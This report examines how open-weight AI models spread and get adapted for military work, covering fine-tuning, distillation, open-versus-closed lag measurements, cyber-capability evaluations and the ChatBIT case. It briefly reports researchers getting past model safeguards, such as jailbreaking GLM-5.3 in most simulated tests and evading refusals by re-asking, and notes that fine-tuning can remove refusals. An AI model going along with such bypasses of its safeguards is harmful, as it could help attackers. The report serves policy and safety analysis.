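# Open-weight AI models and the control of their military uses

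## From a trained model to a military system

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta and OpenAI in the United States, and Mistral in France all publish such models. Most users are civilians, but nothing in a downloaded file prevents an army from using it. The developer can't monitor or cut off people who run downloaded copies, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. People who want to limit the military uses of AI therefore disagree about whether limits could still work during development, at publication, or later, when somebody builds the model into a weapon or a headquarters system.

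### Weights and training

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, set by a number called a weight. In training, a developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. The weights store what the network has learned. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that a model's design and training data matter too, but they matter mainly to someone who wants to recreate the model. Running it requires the file of weights, a comparatively small amount of code and a suitable computer.

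Training has two main stages. Pretraining, the first and far more expensive stage, gives the model its general abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months, billions or trillions of examples, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task. A hospital might use radiological images, and an intelligence agency could use satellite photographs. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can use the same procedure to remove those refusals.

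In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student gains much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost, and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot produce a model better than the best existing one, because it needs a teacher, but it spreads abilities quickly. It also works on closed models, because it requires only their outputs. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose smaller distilled versions include one that runs on a personal computer.

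### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

People can use a closed model only through its developer's servers. Some developers sell fine-tuning on those servers, so a customer can adapt the model without holding the weights. An open-weight model is available for download. Many people call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires developers to publish the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither.

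The same definition requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose, so an open-source licence cannot exclude military use. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3 prohibits military applications, which alone would disqualify the model as open source. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes this prohibition as hard to enforce once the model is released. For most military purposes, whether a model qualifies as open source makes little practical difference, because the weights are enough to run and adapt it.

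Publication also can't be undone. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies keep circulating. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which no single party controls distribution.

### The steps and who takes them

| Step | Who acts | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists in universities and companies | Funding, experiments, some computing power |
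| Pretraining | A limited number of well-funded developers | Vast datasets, very large numbers of chips, specialised staff |
| Release | The developer's management | A decision to publish and somewhere to put the file |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights, including contractors and military laboratories | A small dataset, some chips, competent engineers |
| Application | Defence contractors and armed forces | Sensors, military data, hardware, integration, testing |
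| Use in the field | Commanders and operators | Training, upkeep, fresh data |

The process is less orderly than the table suggests, because armed forces appear to influence its first step as well as its last. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) traces military funding of AI research back to the field's beginnings in the 1960s. It also cites a study by Widder and colleagues of US Defense Department grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, which found that even programmes for "basic research" favoured proposals that fit the department's aims.

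A downloaded model also needs expensive hardware to run. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues priced the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Running it at reduced numerical precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Full fine-tuning needed 3.25 terabytes of memory, or 41 such chips, at a little over $1 million. Cheaper methods of fine-tuning adjust only a small set of added weights, sometimes with a loss in performance. A cost of $1 million would be prohibitive for many university groups but not for a defence ministry, and it is less than one per cent of what a leading model costs to develop.

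Applying a model is slower and messier. According to *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, military users want a model that uses little power, is secure and reliable, and can run on their own machines. They may also have to retune it on government data as conditions change, so they need contractors who can maintain it for years. A dispute in February 2026 gives some idea of the delays. The Pentagon threatened to blacklist the AI company Anthropic for refusing to lift limits on the use of its closed model, Claude. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cites sources who said the military might wait three months or longer before it again had such a powerful tool on its classified networks. Since rival models already existed, most of that time would presumably have gone on approval and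 installation.

### Four military uses

*Intelligence and staff work* relies on language models, which can sift raw intelligence, summarise reports and draft paperwork. NATO's Science and Technology Organization has sponsored research on conversational AI for military users. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) surveys this research and the drawbacks of commercial models, including invented facts and political bias. ChatBIT, a Chinese model built on Llama, also belongs to this category.

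*Target recognition* relies mostly on vision models, which mark the objects in an image. The best-known example is Project Maven, under which Google developed computer vision for US military drones. Google did not renew the contract because its employees protested. Target-recognition models can be small enough to run on a chip aboard the aircraft, with no link to a data centre. However, *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that large commercial models are also starting to be used for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

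*Autonomous navigation* lets a vehicle find its way without a pilot or driver. The US Air Force's experimental AI-powered F-16s are an expensive example. Small drones generally use compact vision models with ordinary control software. A large language model would need too much computing power and run too slowly to navigate them.

*Cyber operations* use language models, because program code is a kind of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. State-linked attackers already use general-purpose models in their operations.

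### The argument against relying on restraint

Many researchers would prefer that their work not end up in weapons, and some refuse military money or contracts. A common reply is that such refusals cannot achieve much. Its premises are these:

1. Making a capable general model is the hardest step on the way to a military system.
2. The results of that step become public, as weights, papers or code.
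3. The steps that remain are cheaper, and many more people can carry them out.
4. Restraint by leading researchers will therefore not prevent weaponisation.

Premise 1 fits language models well but target recognition poorly, because a small vision model never needed hundreds of millions of dollars, and for a well-funded army the hardest step may be applying the model. If small models are enough for a drone, restraint in frontier language modelling does even less to limit drones than the argument supposes.

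Premise 2 is true of much of the field at present. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, says in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that misuse becomes much easier once others can take a large model's weights and fine-tune them, and he calls releasing them "crazy". Publication is a choice, so researchers can make premise 2 less true by withholding weights, but not by turning down a defence contract and then publishing them. A single refusal does little, however, if a competitor releases something similar the next month. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, treat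 managing AI risks as a collective action problem that developers cannot solve without governments.

Premise 3 has good support. NTIA finds that customising a model typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expects the gap to widen.

The conclusion that companies cannot prevent military use by withholding their models needs more care. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that even if every big technology company refused to supply the Pentagon, the department would still have the dozens of open-weight models it has already deployed. However, those models may be weaker than the ones it would lose, and a few months without the best tools can matter in a war. Withholding models may therefore still delay military uses that it fails to prevent.

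*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this delay as the time an actor needs to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model. It assumes a constant success rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). An actor may have several routes to a substitute, such as its own research, theft, distillation or a foreign release. If these are independent, their rates add up, so each extra route shortens the wait. In the paper's baseline, a sophisticated adversary has λ = 0.95, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years and a 39 per cent chance of still having no substitute after one year, falling to 6 per cent after three. For a small group with no other route to the capability, λ is close to zero, so withholding the model denies it the capability almost indefinitely.

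The figure of 0.95 is an unmeasured assumption, so these percentages only illustrate the logic. By that logic, the argument seems most convincing for the armed forces of large states, which have many routes, and much less convincing for a militia. Commey also allows for a lag between the release of weights and their effective use. An actor gains effective access to Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, only once it also has what must accompany the weights.

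Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia would dispute the conclusion on other grounds. They want researchers to refuse military collaborations as part of a wider effort that includes unions, strikes and coalitions, and they credit the protests over Project Maven with slowing Google's return to military work. An argument about isolated refusals does not fully address their position.

### "Easier" to do and "easier" to control

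People who accept the argument often also recommend moving control to the easier steps that remain, fine-tuning and application, on the grounds that the hard step is over and its results are public. "Easier" can mean two things here.

If it means "easier to carry out", the claim is largely right for fine-tuning, given the cost figures above, but only partly right for application, which can take a rich military months.

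Fine-tuning an open-weight model for military use is cheap, and cheap steps are often hard to police. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recounts. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large number of chips needed for pretraining. Fine-tuning has no such bottleneck. An engineer can do it on rented or privately owned machines without the original developer knowing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise contrasts closed models, whose deployers control every point of access, with open-weight models, which people can modify and share without oversight.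 Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect control over which systems get built and how they spread to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

There is still a reasonable case for controlling the later steps. An army that fields a weapon in quantity usually has to budget for it, buy parts, hire contractors, run tests and train operators, and a legislature or an inspector can get evidence of some of this even if the fine-tuning is invisible. Rules can also apply to the weapon regardless of which model it uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for such rules for weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, based on how the models behave. Once a model's weights are public, the later steps are also the only ones at which anyone could still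 intervene with that model, even if they are awkward to police.

The government that orders a military application is usually the one best placed to control it. It can set binding rules for its own forces and suppliers if it wants to, but those rules do not apply to a foreign army that has downloaded the same model weights, and they may not apply to a volunteer workshop assembling drones from commercial parts.

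In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner doubts that stopping the spread is the right aim. She recommends using "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, to prepare defences. How useful that advice is depends on how long the buffer lasts.

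## How AI capabilities spread through released models and code

New capabilities in general-purpose language models have recently become widely available roughly three to seven months after they first appeared. The figure depends on which skill the testers choose and what they count as catching up. None of the measurements covers the small vision models that drones use to recognise targets. A developer that withholds its model's weights blocks only some of the routes by which capabilities spread.

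### Downloads and mirrors

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks because it thought these abilities were risky, and used the time to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and pass on the files.

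Those two weeks were Z.ai's last chance to change its mind. Once weights are public, people copy them to their own machines and to other websites (mirroring), and every copy works as well as the first. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 640 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the whole model fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Somebody could use that drive to copy the model onto a military network that has no internet connection.

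The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that after releasing a model's weights, a developer permanently loses oversight of its users and the ability to repair safeguards when somebody finds a hole in them. The only remaining protection is whatever tendency to refuse the developer trained into the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They were writing for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but AISI had a similar experience with other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got round the refusal by asking again.

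### Derivative models

Anyone who downloads a model can publish an altered version. Nous Research and Arcee AI altered Meta's Llama 3 70B to make Hermes 2 Theta, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists as a separate model. Developers of such derivatives start with what the original model learned in pretraining and pay only for what they add.

GLM-5.3 gives a better idea of how much a developer can improve a model after pretraining. Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and that "every gain comes from post-training", which includes fine-tuning. So within about two months, Z.ai turned a model it had already published into a markedly better hacking model without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

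Because GLM-5.2's weights were public, other developers could have tried the same post-training. Few would have had Z.ai's staff, data and chips, and post-training on this scale may cost far more than ordinary fine-tuning. Still, tests at release give only a lower limit on what people may later get a model to do. A government that clears a model for publication because it lacks a dangerous capability is also assuming that nobody will later train the model to have it.

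### Compression and cheaper hardware

Quantisation makes large models easier to run by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. At four bits per weight instead of sixteen, GLM-5.3 would shrink from 640 gigabytes to 160. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At four bits per weight, it would still take up 1.4 terabytes.

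The other way to save hardware is to wait for a smaller model that does the same work. Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from June 2024, scores 119.4 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, close to the 119.6 scored by a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This seems to happen fairly regularly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier (the best models of the day) within a year or less.

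According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. A ship or a field headquarters could presumably carry a server, but a small drone could not.

People without suitable hardware can rent it from hosting companies, and prices have dropped quickly. By Mozilla's count, the price of using the cheapest GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

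### Published methods and code

Papers and code let other developers build their own models without the original weights. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could get much better at hard problems by learning to reason at length before answering, but it kept most of the method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model, which would have remained public even if every copy of R1 had been deleted.

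Open releases are usually incomplete. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The omission mainly hampers people who want to rebuild a model from scratch.

Publishing ordinary software can also be dangerous now that open-weight models are so good at analyzing code. When programmers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, the fix is often public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 reverse-engineered such fixes for the Firefox browser and produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

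### Distillation from closed models

Distillation can spread a model's capabilities even when its developer publishes neither weights nor methods. The copier sends the closed model many questions and tasks and stores the replies, including code and records of how the model carried out long jobs. The copier can often discard bad replies automatically, for instance by running the code to see if it works, and then trains its own model on the rest. The developer of the closed model can ban suspicious accounts, but each request may look like one from an ordinary customer.

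Distillation shortens the lag but doesn't remove it, because the teacher model has to exist first. It also passes on only the abilities that appear in the teacher's answers. Kimi K3 may be an example. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. K3 does nearly as well as leading closed models on many general tests but much worse on hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had few good examples to learn from.

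This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a developer that put less effort into cyber training would get the same pattern of scores. If it is right, filters on a closed model also keep the filtered skill out of models distilled from it. That benefit may not last long, since Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability through post-training within weeks of K3's release.

### How to measure a lag

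To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a researcher takes the best open-weight model available on a given day and counts back to the day a closed model first reached its score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for several models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

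The lag at release therefore understates how far open models trail the frontier on average. If open developers released a model every 100 days, and each one matched the frontier of 64 days earlier, the lag would grow from 64 to 164 days before each new release and would average 114.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was for a while level with the best closed model.

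Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, put open-weight models an average of four months behind the leading closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It judged significance by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating the scores. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these samples, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

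These two studies are weak evidence that the gap is widening, even though the estimate rose from three months to four. Four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, and between the studies Epoch switched from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days.

### Tests of hacking ability

Governments have put more effort into measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber operations than in any other military use. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from some suited to a technically minded novice to others that need a specialist with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

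AISI also ran the models on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this network as a closed model released just under seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. AISI puts the overall lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls partway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks also have no defenders watching for intruders, so they are easier targets than well-protected real ones.

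UK AISI and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores rather than a lag in months. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading US models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. On average, those models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never did. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in.

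In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was about as capable at cyber tasks as closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Open-weight models | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | General | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average; 6 under the stricter rule |
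| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of end date. AISI counted from one model's release to another's. Epoch seems to have counted back from October, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Its weights had been public for about seven weeks by then. Subtracting those weeks leaves a lag at release of around five months, which is within AISI's range. The October figure therefore doesn't show that open-weight models have lost ground since July.

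The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the skill tested. Mozilla found K3 level with or ahead of closed models at building websites, but clearly behind at professional office work. On a test of finding several scattered facts in a very long text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. That weakness could matter to an intelligence analyst, but it would mostly disappear in a general index that averages scores across skills.

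Public benchmarks may also make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is, because developers can tune a model to do well on public questions. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse, relative to closed ones, on tests whose questions are private, and suspects that their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. The measured lag is also too small because the same index leaves out closed models with too few public results, and because leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

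In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. For example, once open and closed models both score close to 100 per cent on an old test, the gap between them seems to vanish, even if the closed models are far ahead on harder work.

### From months to ability

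The lag in months is a poor measure of how much weaker open-weight models are, because that also depends on how fast frontier models are improving. If the length of task that frontier models can manage doubles every *D* months, and open-weight models trail by *L* months, then open-weight models can manage tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as frontier models can.

METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models could complete on its largely software-based tests was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, open-weight models four months behind the best closed models could complete tasks about 46 per cent as long (2^(−4/3.6)), and models seven months behind could complete tasks about 26 per cent as long. If the best closed models could complete tasks that take a person 20 hours, open-weight models could complete tasks of about nine hours with a four-month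 lag and five hours with a seven-month lag.

This calculation is only illustrative because it combines a doubling time from one set of tests with lags from others. Other inputs give somewhat smaller gaps. Mozilla used METR's earlier data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which puts open-weight models at 57 per cent of closed models' task length. For hacking, AISI estimated in February 2026 that task length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Combined with AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months, that gives 55 to 36 per cent.

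The formula also means that a constant lag becomes a larger handicap when progress speeds up. This is a concern for an army whose rival has the newest closed models, but not for one that only wants its intelligence reports summarised, once an open-weight model can do that well enough.

### Falling compute costs

Better algorithms and chips make any given level of ability cheaper to train, but this may not leave everyone with similar models. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why by separating an *access effect*, by which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, by which every actor gets more performance from its existing budget.

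Suppose an ability takes 100 units of computing to train, and one developer has 100 units while another has 25. If efficiency doubles every year, the second developer gets the ability after two years, when its 25 units do the work of 100. By then the first developer's 100 units do the work of 400, so the second is still behind by a factor of four. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio of the first developer's computing to the second's.

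The access effect is visible in Epoch AI's data. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took under a tenth as many operations and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, and distillation could account for some of the reduction in operations.

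Once a model's weights are published, others can use it without waiting until they can train their own. A militia that could never afford to train the model gets the capability on the same day as a defence ministry, if it can get the hardware to run it.

The performance effect helps defenders in one way. The best-funded developers usually reach a dangerous ability first and can use the time before others get it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 gave the public strong abilities of the same kind about five months later.

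### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Access to chips is the most obvious influence on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, about 10 per cent. They also find that the amount of new capacity is doubling every nine months. If closed American developers keep getting most of it, their computing budgets will grow relative to those of open-weight developers, and open-weight models will take longer to catch up.

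Developers of open-weight models could also stop publishing their best models, for commercial reasons or because a government restricts release. Alibaba already keeps Qwen 3.6 Plus on its own servers, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. In Epoch AI's table, Muse Spark scores 155.1, about the same as a closed model from two months earlier. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the same month as Muse Spark, scores 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, open-weight models would have been about two months behind closed ones that month.

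On the other hand, more frequent releases would shorten the average lag even if each new model were no closer to the frontier when it appeared. More post-training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3 would also shorten it, as would distillation that gets past the filters. Mozilla's figures show open-weight models improving faster than closed ones, with the length of tasks they can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed in under a year. But METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the frontier has since sped up, so that extrapolation no longer looks reliable.

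These measurements are also relevant to Commey's estimate of how long withholding a model delays a sophisticated adversary. Commey assumed an average wait of 1.05 years for a substitute, which gives a 39 per cent chance that the adversary would still have none after one year. If the average wait were four to seven months, that chance would fall to between 5 and 18 per cent. But the measured lags end on the day the weights are released, and an army that downloads them would still have to make the model useful for military work.

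## Fine-tuning an open-weight model for military work

The open-weight models that armed forces download are usually good at general tasks but contain little information about military work. Fine-tuning is a common way to specialise them, and it needs very little computing power. In the best-known Chinese case, researchers with ties to the PLA used about 100,000 examples, which a single chip could probably have processed in less than a day. Their published results don't show that an army could rely on the model. Fine-tuning on this scale mostly improves how a model uses information from its earlier training, so it can't make up for missing data or a weak base model.

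### What goes in and what comes out

To fine-tune a chatbot, engineers need a base model, a set of examples and some computing power. Each example usually pairs a question with a good answer. A training program has the model predict the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. After one or more passes through the examples, the engineers have a new set of weights that runs on the same software as the old one.

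*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes in unusual detail how US Army researchers fine-tuned language models for Army use. Their centre first used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks during an Army experiment in October 2022. The model often did well, but it did less well with Army jargon. The researchers later downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified documents, over 80 million tokens in all, from the Army's publications website and used them to fine-tune three successive models called TRACLM.

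They trained the first version for 18 hours on 16 older Nvidia chips, using barely cleaned text, and it fell short of what they wanted. For the second, they switched to Meta's Llama 2 7B and added 52,000 general question-and-answer pairs so that the model would respond to questions instead of just continuing the text. It still struggled with follow-up questions. For the third, they used another open-weight model, Mixtral, to turn the Army documents into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, and they added 300,000 general ones. Training Mistral 7B on these took 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, or close to 72 hours including the time Mixtral took to write the pairs. Together, the experiments took several months.

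### Low-rank adaptation

A model's weights are numbers arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the computer has to keep several extra values in memory for each one during training. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. The original matrix W stays fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices:

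W′ = W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. For an input *x*, the model now computes W*x* + BA*x*. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only A and B.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 4096. A square matrix of that width contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 numbers each, so the engineers train 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as the original matrix contains.

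The method relies on the change being simple, even in a complex model, because a product BA of rank 8 can alter the matrix in only eight independent directions. In tests on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, the file of changes was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. An army could therefore keep one base model on a server and swap in small files for different jobs. It could also add BA to W permanently, which gives a model that runs as fast as the original.

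Thinking Machines Lab found that low-rank adaptation learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as engineers applied it to all the model's layers. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than its thin matrices could store. *LoFT* (Tastan) describes a variant that narrows the remaining gap. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so two models with equal test scores may still behave differently outside those tests.

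### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a chatbot for open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news reports and websites. The researchers considered existing language models too prone to inventing facts for this work, so they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. Two of the six authors work at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body; three work at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University of China. The only funding listed with the abstract is a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation, so a search of defence contracts would probably have missed the project.

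The base model was the original LLaMA-13B, which the abstract by Zhang and colleagues names in both Chinese and English, but other sources disagree about this. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, also gives Llama 13B. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. Llama 2 came out in July. OODA Loop's version of the report, under the same title, refers to an earlier model. RSIS names Llama 2. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, links the base to Llama 2 but cites the paper on the original LLaMA.

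The base model was therefore about 16 months old when the paper came out in June 2024. Writing and publishing the paper presumably took some of that time, but ChatBIT still trailed the best closed models by much more than the few months between closed and open releases.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that other researchers had built on the same base model. ChatBIT scored higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, leading by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. These measures count shared words and phrases, so an answer that gets a missile's range wrong by a factor of ten can still score well if the rest of the wording matches. The abstract gives the differences but not the scores, the number of questions or the source of the reference answers. ChatBIT also had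 an advantage because Zhang and colleagues had trained it on military dialogues.

Cheung recounts two examples from the paper. ChatBIT accurately described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory when asked about it, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave an in-depth analysis of two metrics for evaluating weapons, where Vicuna's was superficial. These examples are weak evidence that ChatBIT is reliable, because there are only two and its developers chose them.

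Pomfret and Pang also report that ChatBIT outperformed models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. That figure seems to come from Vicuna's launch announcement, which claimed that Vicuna had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. The figure therefore doesn't show that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4.

There is no public evidence that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. According to Pomfret and Pang, the paper did not specify whether anyone was using ChatBIT, and it described strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as future uses. China's defence ministry did not reply to Reuters.

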